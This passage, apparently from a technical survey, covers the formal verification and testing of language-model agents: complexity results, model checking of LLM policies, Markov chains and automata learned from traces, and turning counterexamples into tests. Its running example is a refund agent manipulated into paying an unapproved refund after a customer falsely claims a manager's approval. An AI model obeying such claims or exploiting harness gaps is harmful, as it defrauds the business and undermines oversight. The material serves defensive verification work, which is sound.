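| Can a ReLU network meet linear constraints on input and output? | exact numbers | NP-complete |
| The same for a network already rounded | linear or bit-level constraints | NP-complete (Alsmann and colleagues) |
| The same for a network still to be rounded | bit-level constraints; number of bits in binary | PSPACE-hard (Henzinger and colleagues) |
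| Must a neural agent eventually reach a given condition? | real-valued states, any number of steps | undecidable (Akintunde and colleagues) |
| Can a neural agent reach an unsafe state? | at most k steps | NP-complete (Akintunde and colleagues) |
| Does a transformer accept any text? | any length, unlimited precision | undecidable (Sälzer and colleagues) |
| The same | length at most n, with n at full size | NP-complete (Sälzer and colleagues) |
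| The same | any length, fixed number of bits | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard (Sälzer and colleagues) |
| The same | any length, each attention step picks one position | EXPSPACE-complete (Bergsträßer and colleagues) |

These results all concern programs that must give the right answer for every network of a certain kind. The shop has only one network and one rule to check, and the results don't establish how hard that single case is. Similarly, knowing that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete was not enough to predict what would happen with the 45 aircraft networks.

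### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Because NP-completeness does not establish how much time a problem needs, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title refers to a running time with an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables n. Any claim that rested on this hypothesis to show that verifying a network must take time exponential in the number of its units has lost that support.

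None of the hardness results in the table depended on it. Katz and colleagues translate 3-SAT into networks, and that translation is still valid. It is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would give every problem in NP a polynomial-time algorithm. The NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems would have no polynomial-time algorithm even if P equaled NP.

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT doesn't necessarily make networks easier to check. Every problem in NP can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translation can make the problem larger. Suppose the translation turns a network with n units into a formula with n² variables, and a new algorithm solves formulas with m variables in 2^√m steps. The algorithm would then need 2^n steps to check the network, which is also the number of on/off combinations of its units.

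### Agents and the halting problem

*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), makes a much stronger claim, that no general method can decide in advance whether an agent is safe. It argues that agents with external memory and repeated tool use are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation. It then describes an agent instructed to simulate some Turing machine M and to delete the root directory if and only if M halts. A verifier that could tell whether this agent is safe could also tell whether M halts, which Turing proved no program can do for every M.

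The argument depends on unlimited memory. An agent with a bounded context, fixed-precision arithmetic and a finite disk has finitely many states. If it is also deterministic, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, and a checker could determine which, given enough time. Checking 10^5000 contexts is still impractical, but the difficulty then comes from the problem's size and structure, and the impossibility proof no longer applies. The other undecidability results above also depend on something unlimited, either the digits of a real number or the length of a text.

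Even for an idealised agent with unlimited memory, the proof rules out only a single program that gives the right answer for every agent. Proofs about particular agents are still possible, as are checkers that sometimes raise false alarms. Engineers already verify programs written in ordinary programming languages, which are also Turing-complete. Checking the harness avoids the question, because if the harness refuses every call that deletes the root directory, the imagined agent cannot delete it whether or not M halts.

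The proof by Shi and colleagues does not support their conclusion that fixed permissions are "structurally incapable of governing probabilistic agent behaviors". They are right, though, that permissions can be too broad. An agent that may read email can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to look for password-reset links, and a rule based only on the tool cannot distinguish these uses.

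### What network verifiers can attempt

Programs that verify neural networks compete every year in VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems and seven competing tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. These are some of the problems that the tools faced:

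| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changing one or more pixels slightly does not change the class |
| Image generators, each joined to a network that judges the image | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | the vehicle in the image appears at about the requested distance |
| Predictors of how long an aircraft component will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | the prediction is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in range |
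| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | changing each input by at most 1/255 does not change the class |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but the tools did not necessarily solve every problem about it. Some of those problems are also easier than the network's size suggests. If only one pixel may change, the values of most units barely change, and the tool has few cases to distinguish. The transformers are a better guide to language models. Their designers deliberately kept them narrow and only two or three layers deep, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as these transformers. The competition also included a sentence classifier, but it had only about 4,000 parameters and took 30 numbers as input.

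Kaulen and colleagues call the verification of neural networks an open problem despite years of effort. This is a fair summary of the evidence, but it does not prove that large networks cannot be verified.

A preprint from April 2026 about checking agents with temporal logic goes further and says that an experiment confirms that verifying language models directly is intractable. In this experiment, a "neural verifier" scored 2 out of 15 (13%) on a set of agent scenarios. But this verifier was a small text classifier trained on 200 labelled traces to predict whether a trace contained a violation. Unlike the tools in VNN-COMP, it did not analyse the arithmetic of any network, and the preprint lists among its limitations that the result does not apply to such tools.

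The score is also strangely low, since random guessing would get about half of a balanced set of yes-or-no questions right. If the score counts correct verdicts, as the fractions suggest, reversing every verdict would have given 13 out of 15, the same as the preprint's best method. I would suspect a fault in the training or the scoring before drawing any conclusion about neural networks. The best method, which checks recorded traces against temporal formulas, was only one scenario ahead of simple conditions tested before and after each action.

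### From one output to a sequence of tool calls

Suppose a verifier could handle a full-sized language model and proved that, for every context in some set, the next tool call is not a refund. The shop would still not know whether its agent can pay an unapproved refund later. When the agent makes some other call, the result is added to the context, which may then fall outside the set. The next proof would have to cover every context that the first step can lead to, and the one after that would have to cover even more.

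The experiments by Akintunde and colleagues show how quickly this grows. Their example is an aircraft system with nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. At every step the pilot can react to the system's advice in three ways, so checking k steps involves 3^k separate problems. In the case where the aircraft stayed safe throughout, one step took 0.6 seconds and six steps took 797 seconds, even with eight problems running in parallel. Each extra step multiplied the time by about four on average, and at that rate twenty steps would take almost 7,000 years. Newer tools are faster, but the coding agents in the runs counted for TomasuLLM made 266 tool calls on average, and each call consists of many tokens.

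Probability bounds also weaken over a sequence of steps. If the chance of a forbidden call is at most 0.1% at every step, whatever happened in earlier steps, the chance of at least one forbidden call in 266 steps can be as high as 23%.

A bound on a single output also can't capture the shop's rule, because the rule depends on what happened earlier. Every call in the path the checker found in the refund model is legitimate in some other conversation. A proof that the language model never requests the refund for B at the wrong time would have to cover everything customers, staff and tools might have written up to that point. The harness, however, can refuse the same call by comparing two order numbers.

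## Building approximate models of what the agent does

When a free choice replaces the language model, the checker finds unsafe paths that the harness permits, but it can't rank them by how likely the agent is to take them. The shop wants to know whether its agent pays for B on A's approval once a week or almost never. Answering that requires adding some description of the agent's learned policy to the model being checked.

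Dantas and colleagues describe two kinds of model, one written in advance that treats the language model as a free choice and one built from records of what the agent did. Engineers can also query the language model about what it would do in each state, or compute bounds on a policy's behaviour over whole ranges of inputs. A clean result from the free-choice model holds for any language model. The other three approaches approximate the agent's behaviour and give up part of that generality.

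### Asking the language model in every state it reaches

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, present a tool that queries a real language model while it builds the finite model. The tool needs five inputs:

- a Markov decision process, which is a transition system where the agent picks an action and chance then picks the next state with known probabilities;
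- a language model f;
- a safety property, such as "the probability of ever running out of fuel is below 0.1";
- a function I that turns a state into a prompt;
- a function O that reads an action out of the answer.

Together they define a policy, π(s) = O(f(I(s))). The tool starts in the initial state, sends the prompt, reads the action, and adds only the states to which this action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Every state now has exactly one action, so only the outcome of that action is random, and the result is a Markov chain. Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, computes the exact probability that this chain reaches a bad state.

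Gross and colleagues tried three small tasks. In the first, a taxi must reach a petrol station before its fuel runs out. In the second, Frozen Lake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice with four holes, and each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the third, a trader buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of the bad outcome, with the number of states and the total time in brackets. The last row shows the results for a conventional network trained on each task by trial and error.

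| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls through the ice | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6; 34 s) | 0.98 (17; 15,276 s) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11; 13 s) | 0.97 (17; 13 s) | 0.15 (691; 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11; 7 s) | 0.96 (17; 3 s) | 0 (48; 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11; 21 s) | 0.96 (17; 14 s) | 0 (94; 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11; 5 s) | 0 (4; 0.5 s) | 0 (48; 8 s) |
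| Trained network | 0 (252; 5 s) | 0.18 (14; under 1 s) | 0 (130; under 1 s) |

These language models were small enough to run on one modest computer, so their scores don't show how well current agents would perform. The running times matter more. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the models' answers, and DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, took about 15 minutes for each of the 17 states on the ice.

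Mistral gets a perfect score of zero for falling through the ice, probably because it never leaves the top row of the grid. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, which fits a policy that always answers "up" there, so that the agent bumps into the edge or slips sideways. Such a policy would also never reach the goal, like the refund agent that follows the shop's rule by refunding nobody.

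The method has three restrictions, all of which matter for the refund agent. The worlds must be small. The language model must always give the same answer to the same prompt, which Gross and colleagues ensure by fixing the random seed. The policy has no memory, because the prompt describes only the current state.

Without memory, the modelled agent can get stuck repeating an action. In the refund model, a staff member's refusal changes none of the four variables, so the next prompt would be identical to the last and the language model would keep asking for approval. A real agent has the refusal in its history and usually does something else.

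The refund model has only 27 reachable states, so the method would need at most 27 queries. If the shop added a variable for the customer's latest message, with ten typical messages as its values, the method would need at most 270. But if the shop added the whole history, and the customer could reply in five ways at each of ten steps, there would be 5^10, or almost ten million, histories. At one second per query, the last step alone would take 113 days.

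Gross and colleagues hope to drop the fixed seed once their software gives access to next-token probabilities. This should work if the answer is a single word such as "up". But when the language model reasons before it acts, the probability of an action is a sum over every piece of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are too many of these to add up.

Testing the language model on only a sample of states takes less computation. Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, do this to find out whether language models understand a task well enough to explain other systems' decisions. A model checker computes the right answers, such as which action is best in a given state. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a model with a billion parameters did worse than random guessing. Gross and Spieker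 caution that a language model can pass the best-action tests and still fail to reach the goal over a whole run. Even if it is wrong in only a few states, every run may pass through one of them.

If Storm finds that the bad state is reachable, the language model chose every action on the path there when given the prompt for that step. This makes the path much better evidence than one found by letting the agent take any available action. But if Storm finds that the bad state is unreachable, the result covers only one language model with one seed and one way of writing the prompt, and the shop would have to repeat the check after changing any of these.

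### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

A team that has already run its agent, even just in a trial, can use the traces to estimate how often one kind of situation leads to another. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses such estimates to warn of danger while an agent is working. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the agent plans to walk out with the stove on, the learned chain gives it an 86% chance of staying safe. A monitor that requires a 90% chance steps in before the agent has broken the rule.

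The method needs traces, a safety property, and a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the situation. For the stove rule, Wang and Wei ask whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether too much time has passed. Each combination of answers is an abstract state, so n predicates give at most 2^n states. An expert also lists the transitions that are impossible, such as a crashed car arriving at its destination.

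A program then estimates the probability of each step between states by counting how often it occurs in the traces. If the traces visit state i a total of n_i times, and state j comes next n_ij times, the estimated probability of that step is n_ij / n_i. In the stove example, 31 of the 184 steps from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen" lead to "stove on", so the estimate is 17%.

The refund agent shows the remaining steps. The dangerous state, u, is the one in which the flag is set and B is selected, but no person has approved B. Suppose the shop's traces pass through u 100 times (these numbers are invented):

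| What the agent does next | Count | Estimate | Smoothed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| refunds B | 10 | 0.10 | 11/103 ≈ 0.11 |
| gets approval for B | 50 | 0.50 | 51/103 ≈ 0.50 |
| only replies to the customer | 40 | 0.40 | 41/103 ≈ 0.40 |

Let x be the probability that the agent eventually pays an unapproved refund for B, starting from u. A refund does so at once, approval ends the danger, and a reply leaves the agent where it was. So

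x = 0.1 + 0.4x,

which gives x = 1/6, or about 17%. A probabilistic model checker solves one such equation for every state. ProbGuard uses one called PRISM.

The last column shows smoothing, which allows for steps that could happen but are missing from the traces. It adds a small number α to each count, so with k possible next states the estimate becomes

(n_ij + α) / (n_i + kα).

ProbGuard uses α = 1. This hardly changes the estimates above, but it matters for rare events. Suppose the traces contained 60 approvals, 40 replies and no unapproved refunds. Without smoothing, x is zero. With α = 1 it is 1/62, or 1.6%, and with α = 0.1 it is 0.17%. Smoothing sensibly keeps the unsafe path in the chain, but the path's probability then depends on the choice of α rather than on any observed unapproved refund.

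### How many runs are enough

Wang and Wei also give a condition under which the estimate is "probably approximately correct", usually shortened to PAC. It means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned chain's answer differs from the true one by at most ε. Each state must have enough visits:

n_i ≥ (1.1 B)² · (2/ε²) · log(2/δ′) · [1/4 − (max_j |1/2 − n_ij/n_i| − 2ε/3)²].

Here δ′ is δ divided by the number of states, and B measures how much small errors in single steps can grow in the final answer. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, four states and B = 1, a state with two equally likely successors needs about 300 visits.

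B is often much larger than 1. For the household tasks it ranged from 1 to 481, and Wang and Wei calculate that they would need between 530 and 100,000 traces. They also tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system, where B reached 10 million to 100 million because the car stays in the same abstract state for thousands of steps. Without smoothing, the self-driving system would need only 185 to 1,016 traces, but the bound would then cover only one property. The experiments used 30 traces per task, so none of the chains they tested has this guarantee.

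An error of 0.1 is also large compared with the risks in question. The 14% in the stove example could then be anything from 4% to 24%.

The chains were still useful for picking out risky situations. Without a monitor, the household agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs. With ProbGuard adding a warning to the prompt whenever the chance of staying safe fell below 90%, this dropped to 14.1%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%.

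The chains' probabilities are harder to trust. On safe drives, the monitor raised no false alarms when it required a 30% chance of staying safe, but it raised them in 75% of cases when it required 50%, and in all cases when it required 70%. Wang and Wei attribute this to the strict thresholds and estimation error. Another likely reason is that they learned the chains from scenarios designed to produce violations, which would make ordinary driving look dangerous. The shop would have the same problem if it learned a chain from conversations with its testers and applied it to customers.

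### History that the chain leaves out

A Markov chain assumes that the next step depends only on the current state. A language model has the whole conversation in its prompt, so the assumption holds for an agent only if the predicates capture everything in the history that affects its next step.

Suppose the 100 visits to u came from 60 conversations. In ten of them, the customer had claimed that the manager had already agreed, and the agent refunded B immediately. In the other 50, nobody had made this claim, and the agent got approval, sometimes after one or more replies. The learned chain gives a risk of 1/6, which equals the share of conversations that ended badly, but the real risk is 100% after the claim and zero without it.

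If customers hear about this and half of them start making the claim, the real risk rises to one half, but the chain still gives 1/6. More traces from the original mix of customers would satisfy the PAC condition but would not correct the estimate. Wang and Wei acknowledge that the condition covers errors in counting but not a poor choice of states.

The chain also contains paths that the agent never takes. It assigns a probability of 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% to the path in which the agent replies once and then refunds B. No recorded conversation followed this path, because the agent either refunded immediately or never did. A tester who tried to reproduce it would probably fail.

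Adding a predicate for whether the customer has claimed approval would split u into two states and repair the chain, but somebody has to think of that predicate.

### Choosing the predicates automatically

Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026), in *TriCEGAR*, let a program choose the predicates. Their system records a snapshot of selected variables at every tool call and looks for the yes-or-no question that best predicts which tool the agent calls next. It measures this by information gain,

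IG = H(A) − Σ_b (|B_b| / |B|) · H(A | B_b),

where B is a set of snapshots, B_b is the part of it with answer b, and H is the entropy of the next call A, which is zero when the call is certain. The program splits the snapshots by the best question, then splits each part again, and stops when the gain is too small. The final groups become the abstract states.

At u, the entropy of the next action is 1.36 bits, counting a reply as an action. Asking whether the customer has claimed approval lowers it by 0.47 bits, so the program should find this question if a variable records the answer. In practice, the claim is in the text of a message, and the prototype can't yet form questions about text, only about numbers, yes-or-no variables and collections.

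A more basic weakness of information gain is that it can miss distinctions that matter for safety but don't affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent requests a refund whenever the flag is set, whether or not a person has approved the selected order. When the flag is set, the question "has a person approved this order?" has no information gain, so the program merges the legitimate situation with the dangerous one. The shop should therefore add by hand every predicate that its rule mentions. ProbGuard takes its predicates from the rule but may miss whatever drives the agent's behaviour, so a good model needs both the predicates in the rule and those that predict what the agent does.

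Koohestani and colleagues build a Markov decision process rather than a Markov chain. The model assigns probabilities to the tools' results but not to the agent's choice of tool. Storm then computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures describe the best case, whereas a safety check needs the highest probability of failure. For the refund agent, the lowest probability of an unapproved refund is zero as long as the agent could always do something else.

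TriCEGAR is named after CEGAR, which uses spurious counterexamples to refine an abstraction, but its own refinement step is still only planned. CEGAR replays a counterexample in a complete model to check whether it is spurious. TriCEGAR would instead look for it in the log and treat it as spurious if no recorded run supports it, even though the agent may just not have taken that path yet.

So far there is little evidence of how well this works. Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal traces of random file operations and 1,000 with artificial anomalies. The system detected traces with an unusual length or an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. This suggests that some abstract states were too coarse.

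### Automata learned from agents' traces

Automata learning is an older field that also derives state machines from recorded behaviour, and several groups applied it to language-model agents in 2026. The methods usually start with a tree of all the recorded action sequences, in which runs share a branch until their actions differ. They vary in which nodes they merge.

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) merges all nodes that follow the same action. Each state then stands for the last action, and there is one more state than there are kinds of action. On twelve public datasets, this gives between 7 and 43 states, with 19 for the retail part of tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. Building an automaton takes at most about 0.1 seconds. The automata replay at least 99.7% of the steps in runs they were not built from, and they reject at least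 99.9% of real sequences whose actions have been shuffled.

This contrasts with the 10^5000 contexts of even a small language model. The two results are compatible because the automaton describes which kinds of action follow one another and leaves out the text and the order numbers.

Cho and colleagues measure how predictable an agent's next action is, using the average surprise in bits over five datasets. The average is 2.44 bits for a predictor that uses only how common each action is, 0.93 for one that uses the last action, and 0.73 for their best predictor, which also uses a longer stretch of history. So the last action accounts for most, but not all, of what they can predict.

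These automata are risky for safety checks for two reasons. First, the method deletes any transition that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way to continue. This removes noise, but it might also remove a single unapproved refund in a thousand runs. Second, the automata are worst at detecting missing steps, such as the missing approval before a refund. When Cho and colleagues deleted one action from a real sequence, the automata rejected 61% to 98% of the results, depending on the dataset.

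Rare transitions also need a lot of data. If each of r transitions appears in a run with probability at least p, then

N ≥ (1/p) · ln(r/δ)

runs are enough to see them all with probability 1 − δ. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 693 runs. If the rarest transition occurs once in ten thousand runs, it comes to about 69,000.

In tau2-bench, automata built separately for four language models share 80% to 92% of their main transitions. A single automaton built from the runs of all four also replays each one's runs without an error, though this alone proves little because those runs were used to build it. Cho and colleagues conclude that the harness shapes the structure more than the language model does. The language models still differ in their tendencies, since a predictor of failed tasks ranked a failing run above a passing one 88% of the time for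 the language model it came from, but only 79% for the others. The shop could therefore probably keep the structure of a learned automaton when it changes the language model, but should estimate the probabilities again.

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm called Alergia, which merges two nodes only if what follows them looks statistically alike. The states in its model can therefore reflect earlier events. In the refund example, Cho and colleagues would treat "select B" after an approval for A and "select B" at the start of a conversation as the same state. Alergia would keep them separate if the agent behaved differently after each and there were enough runs to detect the difference.

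The ATLAS experiments used an agent that tries to gain full control of vulnerable Linux machines. It made 20 attempts on each of 12 machines, with at most 20 turns per attempt. A language model sorted the commands and their results into categories, such as "discovered an exploitable file". One of the resulting chains has 57 states but is based on at most 400 turns, about seven per state, so its probabilities are rough.

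The chains contain useful information. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used them to suggest one step at a time to a much smaller language model, its successes rose from 1 in 60 attempts to 23 in 60. They haven't yet run a model checker on the chains.

A learned automaton works better alongside the hand-written model than alone. Since the shop's agent sometimes refunds B right after selecting it, an automaton based on the last action allows a refund after any selection, including the first one of a conversation. The real harness rejects that call because the flag is not set. If the checker runs the product of the automaton and the refund model, the automaton determines which calls the agent can attempt, and the refund model determines which of them run. This removes the spurious path and leaves only the agent's choices approximate.

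### Bounding a small policy over regions of inputs

Before language-model agents became common, Edoardo Bacci and David Parker developed a more rigorous way to include a neural policy in a finite model. Their method was for reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error which action to take. Their *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers networks that choose actions at random with learned probabilities.

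The method starts from the network, the equations of its environment, and a set of starting situations. The network takes a few numbers as input. For a car that follows another, these might be the distance and the difference in speed. The method divides the possible values into boxes, for example all distances from 20 to 25 metres combined with all speed differences from 1 to 2 metres per second. For each box, a solver computes bounds that hold everywhere in it, for example that the network brakes with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The equations determine which boxes the car can reach next. If the bounds are too loose, the method splits the box and tries again.

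The result is a Markov decision process with intervals in place of exact probabilities. A model checker assumes the worst value in each interval and computes an upper limit on the probability of a crash. This limit covers every starting point in a box, including untested ones. A path in this model is a sequence of boxes, and it may be spurious because different steps may rely on different points within the same box. The limit applies only to this network and may be far above the real risk, but it is proven, unlike an estimate from traces.

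Text can't be grouped into such boxes. Every value between 20 and 25 metres is a distance, and a car at 22 metres behaves much like one at 22.1, but nothing lies between "the manager agreed" and "the manager refused". A language model does turn each token into a list of numbers, so a solver could draw a box around a message's numbers. But almost every point in that box would correspond to no text, and other wordings of the same claim would probably lie outside it. Even amounts of money have this problem, since a language model processes "99" and "100" as different tokens, not as neighbouring points on a scale.

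The questions about text that Koohestani and colleagues plan for TriCEGAR would also divide this space of numbers with a flat boundary. That may sort recorded messages well, but it doesn't limit what the language model does with other messages on the same side of the boundary.

### Counterexamples made of several paths

For the shop's original rule, any path to an unapproved refund is a counterexample, however unlikely it is. This changes when the rule contains a probability. Suppose the shop accepts some risk and requires that, from u, the probability of an unapproved refund is at most 15%. The chain violates this, since the probability is 1/6. But no single path shows it, because the most likely one has a probability of only 10%. The checker has to collect paths until their sum exceeds the limit:

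| Path from u | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| refund B | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| reply, refund B | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| reply, reply, refund B | 0.016 | 0.156 |

Together these three paths are the counterexample. If the limit were "less than 1/6", no finite set of paths would be enough, because the sum approaches 1/6 without reaching it.

Sets of paths can get very large, so a checker may instead return a critical subsystem, a part of the chain that already contains enough probability to break the rule. Koohestani and colleagues mention this as the other common form. Here the subsystem consists of u, the reply that leads back to u, and the refund.

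A tester can't just run such a counterexample, because each path in it is only part of the evidence. In the conversations described above, the agent never took the second or third path. The most likely path is usually the best one to try first. Testers should not use the estimates to rule out paths, though, since a path with an estimated probability of zero may be possible but missing from the traces. The free choice remains the better way to find unsafe paths, and a learned chain can then help rank them.

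| | Asking the language model in each state | Learning a chain from traces | Bounding a policy over regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | finite model with probabilities, language model, prompt format, rule for reading answers | traces, predicates or a way to choose them, safety property | small network, equations of the environment, starting region |
| Steps | query, read the action, add the next states, repeat, check | abstract, count, possibly smooth, check | divide into boxes, bound the actions, split loose boxes, check |
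| A returned path | actions the language model really chose for those prompts | steps that occurred in the traces or that smoothing added, perhaps never in this order | a sequence of boxes, possibly spurious |
| A clean result no longer covers | other language models, seeds and prompts, or an agent with memory | rare behaviour missing from the traces, relevant history missing from the predicates, a different mix of users | any other network |
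| Main obstacle for the refund agent | the conversation is not in the state | unapproved refunds may be too rare to appear | text has no regions to bound |

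## Turning a path into a test of the real agent

The checker found a path in which the shop refunds order B although a person has approved only order A. The path has four abstract steps, so to try it on the real agent, a tester must add orders, messages and staff answers. Engineers have turned the output of model checkers into tests since the 1990s, so much of the method already exists. The new difficulty is that an agent may not follow the path.

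### Counterexamples as tests

An analyst normally uses a counterexample to find the cause of a violation, but it is also very useful as a test case. *Testing with model checkers* (Fraser, Wotawa and Ammann, 2009) reviews the first decade of this practice.

A checker can generate tests even when the model contains no rule violations. The tester picks something that a test should cover and gives the checker the claim that it never happens. For example, *Issues in Software Testing with Model Checkers* (Okun and Black, 2003) describes how a tester who wants to visit every state of a machine can claim that it is never in state 1, never in state 2, and so on. If a state is reachable, the checker disproves the claim about it by returning a path to that state, which software can turn into an executable test. *Specification Test Coverage Adequacy Criteria = Specification Test Generation Inadequacy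 Criteria?* (Heimdahl, George and Weber, 2004) calls such a claim a trap property. The model checker UPPAAL has this kind of test generation built in. Its *Generating Traces* documentation describes how to save the answers to such queries as tests, and how to add random paths until a new one adds no coverage.

For the refund model, a tester might use these trap properties:

| What a test should cover | Claim given to the checker | A shortest witness |
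|---|---|---|
| a refund | *refunded* is always empty | select A, approve, refund A |
| refunds on both orders | *refunded* never contains both A and B | select A, approve, refund A, select B, refund B |
| the flag is set for an unapproved order | whenever the flag is set, the current order is approved | select A, approve, select B |

The first witness is a good control because it shows whether the agent can complete an ordinary refund. The third witness leads to the state just before the violation. Once the shop repairs the harness, the third claim is true, so it has no witness. The second witness then needs another approval.

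Covering many such goals doesn't guarantee good tests. Heimdahl and colleagues tried trap properties on a model of an aircraft's flight guidance system and made 100 faulty versions of it. The 246 tests generated to cover the values of the variables found 32 of the faults, the 342 for transitions found 58, and the 424 for conditions found 56. Random tests that took the same effort found 66.

Most of the generated tests were only one step long. An aircraft has two copies of the system, and the active copy can command the other into any state. The checker returned the shortest path to each goal, which usually made the copy under test inactive and had the other copy command it directly. Those tests never exercised the logic that contained the faults. When the researchers required the copy under test to stay active, the tests for variable values found 46 faults instead of 32, but the tests for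 transitions found only one more, 59 instead of 58.

Models of agents can contain similar shortcuts. If the model includes the refunds that the shop's staff can make from their own screens, the shortest path to an unapproved refund is one in which a staff member pays it and the agent does nothing. The tester has to exclude that step before the checker returns a useful path.

A simplified model also has to meet a different requirement for tests than for proofs. Okun and Black point out that, for tests, every path the checker returns from the simplified model must be possible in the original. The refund model doesn't guarantee this because it is an over-approximation, so the tester has to run the path on the harness to confirm that it is real.

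A test must also make the fault visible. In the refund path, the fault occurs at the third step, when selecting B leaves the flag set, but nothing changes outside the harness until the refund. A test that stopped at the third step and checked only the tools' results would pass. Okun and Black address this by joining the model to a copy that contains a deliberate fault and having the checker search for a path on which the visible outputs differ. With the repaired and unrepaired refund harnesses as the two copies, such a path needs at least four actions, and the refund path is one of the shortest.

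### From abstract steps to concrete ones

When a model simplifies the data, its paths contain simplified data too. Rayadurgam and Heimdahl note in *Coverage Based Test-Case Generation using Model Checkers* that the tester must then reverse the simplification. For the refund agent, order A might become order 1041, a kettle for 10 pounds, and order B might become order 1042, a laptop for 900 pounds.

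The model leaves out the conversation, so the path contains no customer messages. The tester has to write messages that give the agent a reason to make the calls in the path. Here the customer wants refunds on both orders, and the staff member approves only the refund for the kettle.

The model's *Approve* step combines the agent's request with the answer, and a refusal changes none of the variables. In the test these are separate events:

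| Event in the test | Step of the path | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| the customer wants refunds on 1041 and 1042 | none | tester |
| the agent selects 1041 | select A | agent |
| the agent requests approval for 1041 | approve | agent |
| the staff member says yes | approve | tester |
| the agent selects 1042 | select B | agent |
| the agent requests approval for 1042 | none | agent |
| the staff member says no | none | tester |
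| the agent requests a refund for 1042 | refund B | agent |
| the harness pays or refuses | refund B | harness |

The tester controls the messages, tool results and approvals, but the agent still chooses its own calls, so the scripted answers should depend on what the agent requests, not on the sequence of its requests. If the script approved the first request and refused the second, an agent that asked about the laptop first would get approval for the wrong order. A safer script approves order 1041 and refuses everything else, however often the agent asks.

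The test environment also needs its own list of approved orders, corresponding to *approved* in the model, because the harness stores only the flag. The test should check the simulated payment service's records to see whether a refund went through. The tool's reply is less reliable because it may indicate success for a payment that never happened.

### Replaying the path with a scripted language model

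The cheapest test replaces the language model with a mock, a program that returns prepared answers immediately and without token charges. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe how they do this at BMW and Amazon Web Services. Their mock has the same interface as the real language model, so the rest of the agent runs unchanged. The software records each run, and the test compares the recorded tool calls with the expected ones.

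For the refund path, the mock returns four calls, which select 1041, request approval, select 1042 and request a refund. The simulated staff member approves 1041. If the payment service then records a refund for 1042, the path is real and the programmers can start repairing the harness. If the harness refuses the refund, the path is spurious and the modeller has to correct the model.

One run is usually enough, because the test is deterministic unless its result depends on timing. The shop can keep the test after the repair and run it with every change to the harness. However, the test does not show whether the real agent would ever make these four calls.

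### Starting the agent just before the last step

The tester can also use the mock for the first part of a conversation and then switch to the real language model. Kohl and colleagues do this with a prototype assistant for drivers. The mock greets the driver, calls the tools that look up the vehicle and the customer, and reports that everything is fine. When the driver asks for winter tyres next Monday, the real language model takes over. The test then checks that the assistant looked up the available appointments and booked the right one.

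For the refund agent, the mock gets approval for 1041, selects 1042, requests approval again and gets a refusal. The real language model then chooses what to do next. A careful agent would tell the customer that the shop has refused the second refund. But if the agent requests the refund anyway, perhaps because the customer insists that the manager agreed to both, the harness pays it because the flag is still set.

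Every run of this test starts at the decision that matters. If only one conversation in fifty reaches this point, starting here gives fifty times as many observations of the decision for the same number of runs. The result estimates how often the agent requests the refund after this history, but not how often real conversations reach this point.

The history is also partly invented. The language model might have worded the earlier calls differently or not made them at all, and the invented parts can affect its next call. Using a history saved from a real run that reached the same point avoids this problem.

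The tester has to run the prepared calls through the real harness. If they only paste the earlier conversation into the prompt, the flag stays false. The harness then refuses the refund, so it looks safe even if it is faulty.

### Letting the agent run from the start

In the most realistic test, the tester prepares the customer, the two orders and the staff member's rule, and the agent handles the whole conversation. The customer's messages can be fixed in advance or come from a second language model that plays the customer.

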